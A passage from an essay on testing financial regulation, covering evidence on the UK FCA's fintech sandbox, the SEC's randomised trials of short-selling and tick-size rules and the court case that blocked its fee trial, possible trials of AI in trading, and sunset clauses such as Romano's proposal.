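The FCA presented several percentages as signs of success, including that 75 per cent of the firms accepted into the first cohort had completed their tests. Osborne Clarke's *Project Innovate* (2017), another law firm's note, reports that the FCA accepted 24 firms, of which 18 were ready to start and six moved to the next cohort. Eighteen is 75 per cent of 24, so the figure probably means that every firm that started a test finished it, which is weak evidence of how well the tests went. Around 90 per cent of the finishers were heading for a wider launch, at least 40 per cent had received investment during or after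 the test, and about a third had changed their business model significantly. With 18 firms, these percentages amount to about 16, eight and six companies. The FCA had no comparison group, and the firms it turned away may have raised money just as often. It acknowledged that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about competition.

The consumer indicators were weaker still. The FCA reported that all the tests had followed its standard safeguards, that it had designed extra safeguards with firms, and that one exit plan had worked. It gave no count of complaints, losses or refunds.

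The individual tests were more informative than the totals. One firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and its best rates were between 5 and 50 per cent cheaper than the best alternative. Firms making such transfers also learned that swings in the currency's value and a shortage of exchanges could disrupt the service. In another test, a large firm and a start-up offered customers a savings tool, and those who used it saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparison group. Of the tests the FCA described, this was the closest to a clinical trial, although people who sign up for a savings tool may already be keener to save.

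The sandbox has worked best in its tests of automated advice. In one test, an experienced adviser sat with each client, checked the software's recommendation and corrected it where necessary. The firm could then use the corrections to improve the software. A reviewer can spot bad advice in a single customer's case, so a small test has a good chance of finding it.

Some businesses could hardly use the sandbox. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue often could not meet the minimum requirements even for a small test, though many would-be insurers could sell policies for an established company instead. Banks refused accounts to several firms, especially those using distributed ledgers, the shared transaction records behind cryptocurrencies. The sandbox therefore produced the least evidence about businesses that need a lot of capital or that banks distrust.

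### Does entry help firms raise money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, provided the comparison that the FCA's figures lacked. The FCA had admitted five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. The economists could therefore compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, which the FCA would also judge good enough to admit. Their main sample covered 56 start-ups in each quarter from the beginning of 2014 to the middle of 2019. In simplified form, they estimated:

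log(1 + capital raised) = β × entered + firm effect + quarter effect + error

"Entered" is 0 until a firm joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect controls for anything permanent about a firm, such as a talented founder. The quarter effect controls for anything that affects all firms at once, such as a boom in venture capital. β is the change after entry that remains once both effects are removed.

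They estimated β at about 0.15, which they interpret as 15 per cent more capital, or about $700,000 on a deal of average size. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1 per cent. They got almost the same results when they compared 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered. The effect appeared soon after entry and faded after about two years.

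The increase in the chance of raising money is easier to trust than the 15 per cent estimate. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of the quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that other methods of handling the zeros also showed a positive effect, so the direction looks sound, though the size is less certain. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues also found that entering the sandbox increased firms' survival rates and patenting.

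The proposed explanation is that the sandbox gives investors information about unfamiliar firms and reduces the burden of regulation. Small and young firms gained most. After firms entered, a larger share of their funding came from first-time and foreign investors, who would have known least about them. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they had less need of a case officer.

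Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same scheme. The FCA may pick firms that were already better, which they call screening, or firms may improve after taking part, which they call momentum. To separate these effects, they matched each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year that never entered the sandbox.

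They found that the sandbox tended to admit stronger firms, but found no evidence that entry helped those firms raise money. The 46 sandbox firms in their sample of company accounts had about 22 employees on average, against 11 for the matched firms. In a separate sample of 38 pairs, sandbox firms raised money in 17 per cent of quarters and the matched firms in 13 per cent. The sandbox firms raised money slightly less often after entry than before it, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

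The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both sets of results are consistent with a modest gain from entering the sandbox. The estimate by Hellmann and colleagues is imprecise because their sample is small. Their figures imply that entry could have done anything from lowering a firm's chance of raising money in a quarter by about 8 percentage points to raising it by about 6. That range includes the 3-point rise in the earlier study, but not a 50% increase, which for these firms would have been nearly 10 points. Hellmann and colleagues also think that part of the gap may be due to differences in how the two teams controlled for company characteristics.

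Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of the industry's other companies raised money after a year. One possible reason is imitation. When the FCA agreed that investors on a crowdfunding platform could certify themselves by passing short online quizzes, later platforms knew that they could probably do the same. Such benefits to other companies may be the best economic argument for the sandbox. But the evidence is thin. The link was statistically clear at only some of the intervals tested, and firms may apply to the sandbox from industries that are about to grow anyway.

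Neither team measured harm to consumers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too soon to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability, and five years later Ahern still found little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. No published study seems to compare complaints or losses among customers of sandbox firms with those at similar firms, or to trace which rules the FCA changed because of a test. Both kinds of study would be feasible. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, so a researcher could match them to complaints data much as the economists matched them to funding data.

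### Endorsement and riskwashing

The funding studies support a common criticism that admission works as an endorsement, although the FCA says it does not pick winners. Cornelli and colleagues found that money started to arrive soon after entry, often before a six-month test could have produced a result, so investors were reacting to the FCA's decision to admit the firm. Deloitte (2018) found that firms applied partly to gain credibility, and the firms it interviewed felt that acceptance had raised their standing with customers and investors.

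The endorsement may do investors more good than harm. A small company with a sound product often has no way to prove it, and investors are right to pay attention to the FCA's screening if it is informative. Customers, however, could easily conclude from hearing that an app "was in the FCA sandbox" that officials tested it and found it safe. When the FCA admits a product, it has judged only that the product is new and has a good prospect of helping customers.

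In *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2021), the political economy scholars Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska accuse the FCA of **riskwashing**, a term they model on greenwashing. A regulator is riskwashing when it makes a company's products seem less risky by assessing and reducing risk in a superficial or narrow way. They give three reasons for the charge: the sandbox makes products marketable without controlling risks to the whole financial system, its work is not transparent, and its staff help to shape the risks they later have to judge.

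The FCA's plan supports the critics on system-wide harm. It requires firms to keep tests too small to endanger the financial system, and tests that small cannot reveal such harm. The critics also have a point about secrecy. The 2017 report described tests without naming the firms or giving most of the results, and the sandbox team declined to answer Brown and Piroska's detailed questions. The concern about case officers working with firms on their products seems easier to address. An officer who has spent months improving a product will find it hard to call it a failure, but the FCA could have someone else review the final report.

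But "riskwashing" is an unfair description of the tests themselves. Refund guarantees, extra capital and human checks on automated advice do reduce the risk to customers. Brown and Piroska also write that participants can get an exemption from needing a financial licence, which the FCA's plan had ruled out. They worked from public documents and secondary sources, and they identify no product that passed through the sandbox and then harmed people. Their deeper objection is that the FCA tries to fix risk product by product and so overlooks how fintech might change society, for example by sorting people into profiles they cannot understand or contest. Better-run tests would not answer that objection. Brown and Piroska want to give more people and institutions the power to block or delay a product.

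The criticism is more apt once a test is over. If an adviser checked every recommendation during the test, a clean result shows that the software and the adviser were safe together. A firm that later drops the adviser is selling an untested service, but it can still mention the sandbox in its advertising.

### Who takes part, and what the rules gain

A regulator that wants to learn from a sandbox also has to consider which firms are missing from it. The early participants were mostly start-ups, and about three-quarters of the first cohort came from London. All of them had chosen to work closely with the FCA and had persuaded it that their products would help consumers. Careless or dishonest firms have little reason to apply. Their absence matters less if the aim is to help good firms enter the market, since ordinary supervision exists to deal with bad ones. But if the FCA uses the results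 to write rules for all firms, a rule that works for a firm with its own case officer may fail with one that is looking for loopholes.

Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, nevertheless regards this kind of learning as a central reason to have sandboxes. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, Nabil (2024) argues that officials who watch firms closely can see how a rule affects businesses and consumers, and then adjust or repeal it for the whole market. On this view, a sandbox has to lead to reform as well as help its participants. Nabil concedes that many American sandboxes have struggled to attract firms and to produce such reform.

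By that standard, the FCA's early record is hard to assess. In 2015 it identified two possible changes to the law, a special licence for testing and a broader power to waive rules, and proposed to revisit them once it had more evidence. Two years later it said it was using what it learned in its supervision and policymaking, but it did not list any rules it had changed. A recent cohort comes closer to what Nabil has in mind. Firms that planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, tried out requirements that the FCA had proposed but not yet adopted, so the FCA was testing its own rules as well as the firms' products. To show that this made a difference, the FCA would need to publish what it changed as a result.

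### The copies, and the record to November 2026

Other governments adopted the idea long before there was evidence about its effects. Nabil cites a World Bank count of 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020, most of them for fintech, and warns that the number is evidence of interest rather than success. At least 11 American states opened sandboxes, while a federal one at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lapsed in 2022. Ahern counts fintech sandboxes in about 70 per cent of EU member states. Many of the sandboxes modelled on the UK's have far fewer resources. A sandbox takes a lot of staff time to help a few firms, and Ahern notes that a simple advice desk may help many more.

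The spread of sandboxes also gives regulators a reason to compete for firms. The FCA's stated wish to keep Britain ahead of the rest of Europe is in tension with its duty to reject weak products, and a government that measures success by the number of start-ups it attracts may be tempted to offer easier terms. There is little sign that this happened in Britain, since the FCA offered speed and advice more than exemptions. Cornelli and colleagues report that Hester Peirce, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had the opposite fear, that a regulator running a sandbox could become a gatekeeper and slow innovation.

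The latest British figures come from the FCA's November review of applications to the sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, a service that helps firms understand the rules (FCA, 2026). AI was the most common technology, featuring in 37 per cent of applications, up from 31 per cent in 2025. The share for the sandbox alone could be higher or lower, and the combined figure does not show how many AI products the FCA accepted. Some 92 per cent of firms were approaching the two services for the first time, and 64 per cent of proposals included something for ordinary consumers. The FCA also runs separate schemes for AI, including AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox.

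The FCA also made a preliminary estimate that around 71 per cent of the firms that had been in the sandbox were still active in September 2026. That seems respectable for a group made up largely of start-ups, but the FCA gave no figure for similar firms outside the sandbox, and the group mixes companies that took part in 2016 with recent ones. The FCA is still checking whether the surviving firms offer the products they tested. The answer would help in judging the tests, because a company can survive by abandoning a bad idea or by selling a harmful product profitably.

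The rise in sandbox applications involving AI also gives the FCA a chance to check whether firms depend on the same few AI suppliers, which tests of single firms cannot show. It could ask each applicant which model it uses and publish the total for each model. This would cost little and require no extra tests.

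## Randomised trials of trading rules by the US securities regulator

The FCA's sandbox has no control group, so nobody can say how customers would have fared without it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has run two tests with a control group. In each, it changed a trading rule for some stocks, left it in place for others, and compared the two groups. A court struck down the SEC's plan for a third test, on exchange fees.

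Suppose the SEC dropped a rule for every stock on the same day, and trading costs fell over the next month. The rule change might be the cause, but so might calmer markets or better software. If the SEC instead drops the rule only for stocks that it picks at random, calmer markets and better software should affect both groups about equally. The effect of the rule change is then:

effect = change in treated stocks − change in untreated stocks

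If costs fall by 5 per cent in the treated stocks and 3 per cent in the others, the rule change accounts for about 2 percentage points of the fall. The method suits stock markets because there are thousands of stocks and computers record every order. Companies cannot choose which group their shares go into, so the trials avoid the self-selection that occurs in sandboxes, where only firms that want to take part apply.

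### Short selling, 2005 to 2007

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In 1938, after a sharp fall in the market, the SEC restricted short sales at falling prices so that short sellers could not drive a stock down. For example, if the last trade was at $28.05 and the best bid was $28.00, a short seller could not sell at $28.00 and had to wait for a buyer at $28.05. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) applied this "uptick rule", and Nasdaq later adopted a weaker version.

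*The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2005 many traders thought these price tests hardly mattered. The smallest price step had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, so short sellers rarely had to wait more than a few minutes to sell. Platforms that handled about 40 per cent of trading in Nasdaq stocks did not apply the test.

The SEC set up a trial in July 2004 as part of Regulation SHO. It took the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large and small American companies, ranked the stocks on each exchange by trading volume and picked every third one. The selection was not strictly random, but it produced two very similar groups. On 2 May 2005 the SEC suspended the price tests for the chosen third, about 1,000 stocks.

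The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), a staff report on the first six months, found that short sales made up a larger share of trading in the treated stocks. The number of shares that short sellers owed at any one time did not differ between the groups, so the price tests had affected how people sold short more than how much they bet against companies. On the first day, treated stocks on the older exchanges underperformed untreated ones by about 0.24 per cent, but returns over six months were similar. Prices of treated stocks moved slightly more within the day, but there was no average effect on daily volatility.

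The staff also looked for signs of "bear raids", in which short sellers push a price below its fair value for a quick profit. If the price tests had been preventing such raids, the treated stocks should have had more sudden falls that soon reversed. They had more reversals within five minutes, but upward jumps reversed as often as falls. Over thirty minutes the staff found no difference.

The SEC's chief economist said in a published speech (SEC, 2006) that nine of the 12 outside experts at a roundtable had explicitly supported removing the restrictions. The other three gave no direct opinion. The SEC repealed the price tests for all stocks in July 2007.

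The financial crisis began within weeks, and some commentators blamed the repeal for the turmoil. In September 2008 the SEC temporarily banned short sales of financial stocks. In early 2010 it adopted a rule that the National Law Review's *Trading Halts and Other Trading Restrictions* calls an "alternative uptick rule". Only after a stock has fallen by 10 per cent in a day does the rule stop short sellers from selling at or below the best bid, and the restriction lasts until the end of the next day.

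The trial could not show whether the old rule would have helped in the crisis. The staff's six months of data came from 2005, a calm year, and the full repeal had removed the control group by the time markets collapsed. *Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective* (2023), a paper from the US Office of Financial Research, points out that governments impose emergency measures in response to events that also move prices, so these measures are poor substitutes for a trial. Had the SEC kept the old rule for a few hundred randomly chosen stocks after 2007, it would have had a randomised experiment running through the worst crisis in decades. This would have done little harm, since the trial had already shown that the rule had little effect in normal times.

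### Wider price steps, 2016 to 2018

The SEC's second trial tested a five-cent minimum price step, or tick, for the shares of small companies. With a one-cent tick, a dealer who buys a share at $10.00 and sells it at $10.01 earns very little. Supporters of a five-cent tick hoped it would help small companies. They argued that dealers in small stocks would earn more and would use the money to publish research and attract investors. In 2012 Congress told the SEC to study whether small ticks were discouraging companies from going public.

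In June 2014 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to design a trial, and it approved their plan in May 2015, according to the NMS Plan Participants' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018). Companies worth up to $3 billion were eligible if their shares cost at least $2 and average daily volume was no more than a million shares. About 1,200 stocks were split equally among three test groups, and about 1,400 served as controls. The trial began in October 2016.

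| Group | Rule during the trial |
|---|---|
| Control | One-cent ticks, as before |
| Test group 1 | Traders could quote prices only in five-cent steps |
| Test group 2 | Most trades also had to take place in five-cent steps |
| Test group 3 | As in group 2, and trades away from the exchanges generally had to offer a better price or a larger size |

The effect depended on a stock's spread, the gap between the best available buying and selling prices. In early data from the NYSE, spreads that had been below five cents necessarily widened, those between five and ten cents widened slightly, and those above ten cents narrowed. Depth, the number of shares available at the best price, rose in all the test groups. Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, found that spreads widened overall and that the small trades typical of ordinary investors became more expensive.

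The hoped-for benefits did not appear. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, reported in its *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019) that stocks with wider ticks did not attract more analysts. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Ends Tick Size Pilot Program, Study Assails Cost, Effectiveness* (2018) cited press reports of a $300 million cost to investors. Those reports drew on research by Pragma, which sells trading software.

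The five-cent rule was due to expire after two years unless the SEC acted to keep it. The SEC had little reason to keep it, since the costs were clear and there was no sign of the main benefit. It let the rule end two trading days early, on 28 September 2018, and Markets Media's *SEC to End Tick Size Pilot Sep 28* (2018) quotes the SEC as saying that this would not harm investors or the data.

The consultancy Greenwich Associates called the trial "a costly failure". That fairly describes the five-cent rule, but the trial was useful because it stopped a bad rule. If the $300 million estimate is right, permanently extending the rule to the control stocks as well would have cost roughly $325 million a year.

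The better criticism is that the SEC could have learned most of this more cheaply. The Roundtable points out that a five-cent tick on a $50 stock is economically similar to a one-cent tick on a $10 stock, so researchers could have compared stocks that were already trading. The US had also cut its tick sizes in 1997 and 2001, with effects close to those an economist had predicted from such comparisons. There was also a theoretical reason to doubt that wider ticks would lead dealers to fund research on small companies, because a dealer who pays for that research also helps every competing dealer in the shares.

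The trial revealed a problem that nobody had been looking for. High-speed traders used the wider spreads to get ahead of other investors by posting their offers on exchanges with unusual fees, where incoming orders were likely to go first. The Roundtable regards this as the main new finding. Advocates of anticipatory regulation hope for discoveries like this, but this one came from exposing investors in 1,200 companies to a rule that critics had correctly expected to fail.

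### The fee trial and the court

Most US exchanges charge one side of a trade and pay a rebate to the other. Under the most common system, the trader who posts an offer gets the rebate, and the trader who accepts it pays a fee, which the SEC capped in 2005 at $0.0030 a share. Brokers usually keep the rebates, so they may send a customer's order to the exchange that pays them most, even when another would serve the customer better. Defenders say rebates encourage traders to post better prices, which benefits everyone.

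In December 2018 the SEC adopted a trial to find out who was right. It planned to assign 1,460 stocks at random to two groups, cutting the cap to $0.0010 for one and banning rebates for the other. The trial would have lasted one year, or possibly two. It covered exchanges but not the private trading platforms that compete with them. Many listed companies asked to be left out, and Greenwich Associates counted more than 30 letters with similar or identical wording, probably from an organized campaign.

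The NYSE and other exchanges sued, and in June 2020 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the trial before the fee changes had taken effect (*New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2020).

Judge Harry Edwards, writing for the court, began from the principle that an agency has only the powers Congress has given it. The SEC relied on its general power to make rules that are "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out securities law. But the law forbids it to burden competition unnecessarily, and the SEC had admitted that the trial might raise investors' costs and impair competition. Edwards wrote that "rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve", whereas the SEC had taken no position on whether the existing fees were a problem and had no permanent rule in mind. It wanted to shock the market, see what happened and then consider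 whether to regulate.

The court did not forbid all experiments. The exchanges themselves accepted that the SEC could run one if the temporary rule met the same legal standards as any other rule. Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that the case was closer than the majority made it sound. She noted that the SEC had studied exchange fees for almost ten years and often ran pilots without a specific instruction from Congress. She thought the SEC could impose some costs to gather information, but it first had to identify a problem and explain how the results would guide its next step.

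The short-selling trial looks much safer by that standard. The SEC had a specific rule to test and had said in advance that it might abolish the price tests, replace them with a uniform one or keep them. The Roundtable had recommended something similar on scientific grounds a year before the judgment. It wanted regulators to publish the proposed permanent rule together with the trial and explain which results would lead to which decision. This would also make it harder to pick out convenient findings afterwards.

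The judgment still poses a problem for anticipatory regulation. Pillard noted that the SEC could lower the cap or ban rebates for every stock if it gave good reasons, so an agency that is confident in its answer may be in a stronger legal position than one that admits it needs evidence. The court's concern was legitimate, since such a trial imposes costs on companies and investors who never agreed to take part. But the less a regulator knows about a new technology, the harder it is to name the problem in advance. Legislators could address this by explicitly allowing the regulator to run trials, with limits on their length and cost.

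### Why a random trial can still mislead

Comparing treated and untreated groups works only if the treatment doesn't affect the untreated group, and in a stock market it often does. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential Pilot Problems*, studied how much short sellers on the NYSE would pay to trade at once, which the uptick rule directly limited. When the SEC lifted the rule for a third of stocks in 2005, short sellers became willing to pay more in those stocks and less in the others, apparently because they moved from the untreated stocks to the treated ones. The fall in the untreated stocks accounted for about half of the gap between the groups, so the gap was about twice as large as the actual rise in the treated stocks.

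In 2007 the error was in the opposite direction. The SEC lifted the rule for the remaining two-thirds, and the stocks that were already exempt became the control group. On the researchers' simplest estimate, the amount that short sellers would pay rose by 3.8 hundredths of a per cent of the share price in the newly exempt stocks and by 1.1 in the control group. A standard comparison would have attributed only the difference of 2.7 to the repeal, understating its effect. The amount probably rose in the control group because traders could now sell a whole list of stocks short at once, including those already exempt.

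These spillover estimates are less reliable than the trial itself, because Boehmer and colleagues had to look at how the control stocks changed over time, and random assignment does not rule out other causes of that change. Some of the spillovers they found for other outcomes disappeared when they adjusted for market conditions. They still regard random trials as the cleanest way to evaluate a rule, but want regulators to consider spillovers when designing the trials.

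People may also behave differently because they know that a trial is temporary. A bank is unlikely to hire analysts for small companies if the five-cent tick that pays for them may end in two years. The lack of new research in the tick trial is therefore weaker evidence against a permanent rule than it first appears, although the argument about competing dealers also counts against one. Traders always know which rules apply to a stock, whereas patients in a drug trial can be kept from knowing who is getting the treatment. A firm that expects to lose from a permanent rule has a reason to make the trial go badly.

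Regulators face a different danger when they read the academic literature on their own trials. Because good experiments are rare in finance, researchers keep going back to the same ones. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, report that researchers have tested more than 400 outcomes using the short-selling trial. At the usual threshold, a test has a 5 per cent chance of showing an effect where none exists. If someone runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is:

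1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Heath and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter threshold for each new study. The usual test requires an estimate to be about two standard errors from zero. They suggest 2.5 if the same experiment has already produced five findings, and 3.0 if it has produced 20. Many published results from the short-selling trial are not statistically significant after this kind of correction.

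Black and colleagues checked whether such results made economic sense. More than 60 papers claimed that the trial had indirect effects, for example that managers of treated companies cut investment, changed their accounting or spent less on workplace safety. These claims are surprising because the trial barely changed how much people sold short. Some papers argue that managers acted out of fear of short sellers, but Black and colleagues found no sign of this in the business press or in letters to the SEC. When they re-examined four leading studies with a sample closer to the real trial, they found minimal support for the reported effects. In *The Road to False Positives*, they add that researchers have a lot of freedom to choose their samples and statistical models, even when the experiment is truly random.

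None of this undermines the SEC's main findings, which concerned outcomes it had chosen before the trial. But a regulator should be wary of unexpected benefits or harms that other researchers report years later.

Economists remain divided about how often such trials are worth running. Harris, Kahn and colleagues (2026), in *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation*, argue that existing data or established theory is often enough to answer the question, and that regulators and companies sometimes favour trials with little scientific value. All four had also worked on the Roundtable's statement. Their argument is weaker for a new technology, which lacks the decades of data available for a familiar rule such as tick size.

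### What trials could show about AI in trading

Neither of the SEC's completed trials was about AI, but the Roundtable's conditions for a useful trial help identify which questions about AI would suit one. The conditions are real uncertainty about the effects, little spillover or strategic behaviour, a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and results that could change people's minds.

Rules that apply stock by stock would be relatively easy to test. For example, the SEC could choose a random half of smaller stocks, require orders from AI systems in those stocks to stay open for a minimum time, and then measure spreads and depth. A few months might be enough, because trading software can respond much faster than a bank can hire analysts. The SEC would need a definition of an AI order that firms could not easily evade, and it would have to check whether the systems moved to the other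 half.

Some effects on customers would be even easier to test. A broker could take the customers who want an AI assistant that suggests trades, give it to a random half of them, and compare how often the two halves trade and how much they earn. Small investors' trades hardly affect one another, so spillovers between the halves would be minor. Such a test could address the concern behind the SEC's 2023 proposal on AI and conflicts of interest, which was that software might steer customers towards whatever earns the firm the most.

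Rules for whole firms are harder to test because there are too few firms. If the SEC made ten large trading firms keep a human in charge of their AI systems and exempted ten others, one firm's bad year could decide the result. Randomising by stock instead would not help, since a firm usually manages its risks across everything it trades.

A randomised trial is least useful for testing whether similar AI models would make a crash worse. The same models would trade both groups of stocks, and panic selling in one would quickly spread to the other. Both groups might collapse together, and the standard comparison, which measures only the difference between them, could find almost no effect. Boehmer and colleagues explain that spillovers are easiest to measure when there are many separate groups, with a different share of members treated in each. To test for a crash this way, the SEC would need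 many separate stock markets with different amounts of AI trading, but it has only one.

The SEC would also have to work faster. More than four years passed between its order to design the tick trial and the end of the five-cent rule. Traders would replace their AI models many times in that period, so the SEC could learn little about any particular model from a long trial. It would do better to test rules that could outlast the models, such as a minimum time that orders must stay open or a limit on how fast a system may trade.

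## Laws with an expiry date: Romano's proposal and Utah's AI statute

The SEC's five-cent tick expired in 2018 because the SEC did not renew it, so nobody had to assemble a majority to abolish it. A sunset clause makes a whole statute expire in the same way unless legislators renew it. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, wants Congress to put one in every major financial law it passes in a crisis. Utah put one in its 2024 AI statute, which has already come up for renewal once.

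### How an expiry date changes the bargaining

The simplest sunset clause sets only an end date, after which the law lapses unless it is renewed. A carefully written one also specifies who must review the law before that date, what they should measure and how a renewal reaches a vote. The EU's AI Act has review clauses instead of a sunset clause, so it stays in force if nobody acts. Renewing a law normally takes the same steps as passing a new one. In the US Congress, that means a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

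Changing the default can matter more than changing the level of support. As an invented example, suppose Congress passes a rule on AI in lending. Five years later, the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 per cent chance of still supporting it. For simplicity, treat the three as independent and ignore vetoes that Congress overrides. A permanent rule ends only if all three have turned against it, so its chance of survival is:

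1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 per cent

A rule with a sunset clause survives only if all three still support it:

0.7³ ≈ 34 per cent

In practice the three often agree, because one party may control them all, and the gap is then smaller. But a single chamber can keep a permanent rule in force, or let a temporary one expire, by refusing to discuss its repeal or renewal. It can also demand changes in exchange for its vote.

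*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate in the first Congress over James Madison's proposal to add an expiry date to a law on import duties. Some members thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal, and Madison's proposal won.

Gersen divides the political effort a law requires into the effort of passing it and the effort of defending it afterwards. An expiry date makes a law easier to pass, because opponents will fight less hard against something temporary. It also discourages attacks in the years just before expiry, when opponents can more easily wait. In the renewal year, the work of passing the law again falls on whoever is in office. The total effort could be higher or lower than for a permanent law, depending partly on the length of the term.

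An expiry date also changes what a law is worth to the groups that lobby for it. In Gersen's notation, v is a law's yearly value to a group, and δ is the weight the group puts on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. A permanent law that nobody repeals is worth v/(1 − δ). A five-year law that nobody renews is worth v(1 − δ⁵)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.95, the five-year law has only 23 per cent of the permanent law's value. With a 90 per cent chance of renewal every five years, the figure rises to about 75 per cent. A group should therefore offer less for a temporary law, but politicians may collect more in total, because the group has to lobby again for each renewal.

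### Romano's argument

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, a 2012 essay that she extended in 2014, Romano argues that Congress passes most important financial laws during or just after a crisis. The press and the public demand action, and a legislator who wants to be re-elected cannot tell them to wait for a proper investigation. But nobody yet knows what caused the crisis, so Congress adopts proposals that campaigners had prepared for other problems.

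Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. It made auditors vouch for the internal controls of listed companies. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks, and she argues that nobody analysed whether it would suit companies of every size and type.

Congress could instead leave the details to specialist agencies, as it did with much of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The 848-page act called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies. A year later, regulators had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that Congress delegates so much to shift blame onto others.

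She also doubts that experts do better when they have more time. Central bankers and bank supervisors negotiated the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, mostly over many years and with little public attention. The accords treated mortgages and government debt as relatively safe, which encouraged banks around the world to hold too much of both. Romano thinks the underlying difficulty is that firms respond to each rule in ways that change the risks, and nobody can predict how. This makes her argument relevant to new technology even where there has been no crisis.

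Mistakes would matter less if Congress corrected them quickly. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement, and 11 years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery. Michael Oxley, one of the sponsors of Sarbanes-Oxley, admitted that given another chance he would have allowed smaller companies more flexibility. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the law professors Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, who use that remark to argue for expiry dates. They call legislation a "one-way regulatory ratchet" because panics can lead to new rules but rarely to their removal.

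Romano therefore wants crisis laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts them. She knows that legislators may wave a renewal through, so her proposal has several other parts:

- The law itself states the tests for renewal. For Dodd-Frank, they might be whether banks have become safer and whether small businesses now pay more for credit.
- A panel of independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president for that law alone, gathers evidence and recommends repeal, renewal or revision.
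- If the committees in Congress ignore the recommendation, it goes automatically to a vote of the full House and Senate.
- Congress funds the review properly, perhaps through a fee on the industry.

Romano took the panel and the forced vote from an earlier proposal by Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice. Breyer had rejected automatic expiry because he feared a minority in Congress could end a popular programme by blocking the vote to renew it. Under his plan, the programme would continue unless Congress adopted a recommendation to change it. Romano would keep the expiry date but limit debate on renewal, as Congress already does for some budget bills, so that a minority could not block the vote.

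Breyer's plan and Romano's would produce the same expert report and the same vote, but in a deadlock Breyer's would keep the law in force and Romano's would let it expire. The choice between them depends on whether keeping a bad law does more damage than losing a good one.

Romano later made the case again with Simon Levin, an ecologist at Princeton. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021) compares the renewal of laws to evolution, in which mutation and recombination let a species adapt when its environment changes. Romano and Levin stress that the aim is to revise rules, not merely to keep or discard them. The comparison helps explain why a law that suited the markets of 2010 may not suit those of 2030. But natural selection works on many variants at once, whereas Congress usually has one law for the whole country and nothing to compare it with. An expiry date would do more good alongside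 the other half of Romano's 2012 proposal, which would let regulators exempt some firms from a rule and study the results.

### What lawmakers can learn before the date

Gersen argues more generally that when a first decision is likely to be wrong, deciding in stages improves the odds of getting it right, because legislators know more the second time. People also tend to overestimate a danger that has just made the news. Their fear fades, and a temporary law lets politicians respond without committing the country to their first reaction. Expiry may also make lobbyists more honest, since those who mislead a committee have to face it again at renewal. Venture capitalists use a similar method when they invest in rounds and can abandon a company between them.

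If the first decision is probably right, however, a second vote adds work and makes it easier for opponents to end a good policy. A temporary law can also produce misleading evidence. Companies may rush to use a tax break before it ends, making it look more effective than a permanent one would be. If compliance needs expensive new systems, they may do the minimum and hope that the law lapses. Dealers in the tick trial, for example, had little reason to hire analysts for a rule that might last two years. Gersen points out that lawmakers could then renew or drop the wrong policies. He thinks expiry works best when the useful information comes from sources such as scientific research and does not depend on how firms respond to the law.

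AI in finance offers both kinds of evidence. An expiry date doesn't stop researchers from studying whether a type of model discriminates against some borrowers. But whether banks build good systems for explaining their decisions depends on whether they expect the requirement to last.

### Coffee's reply

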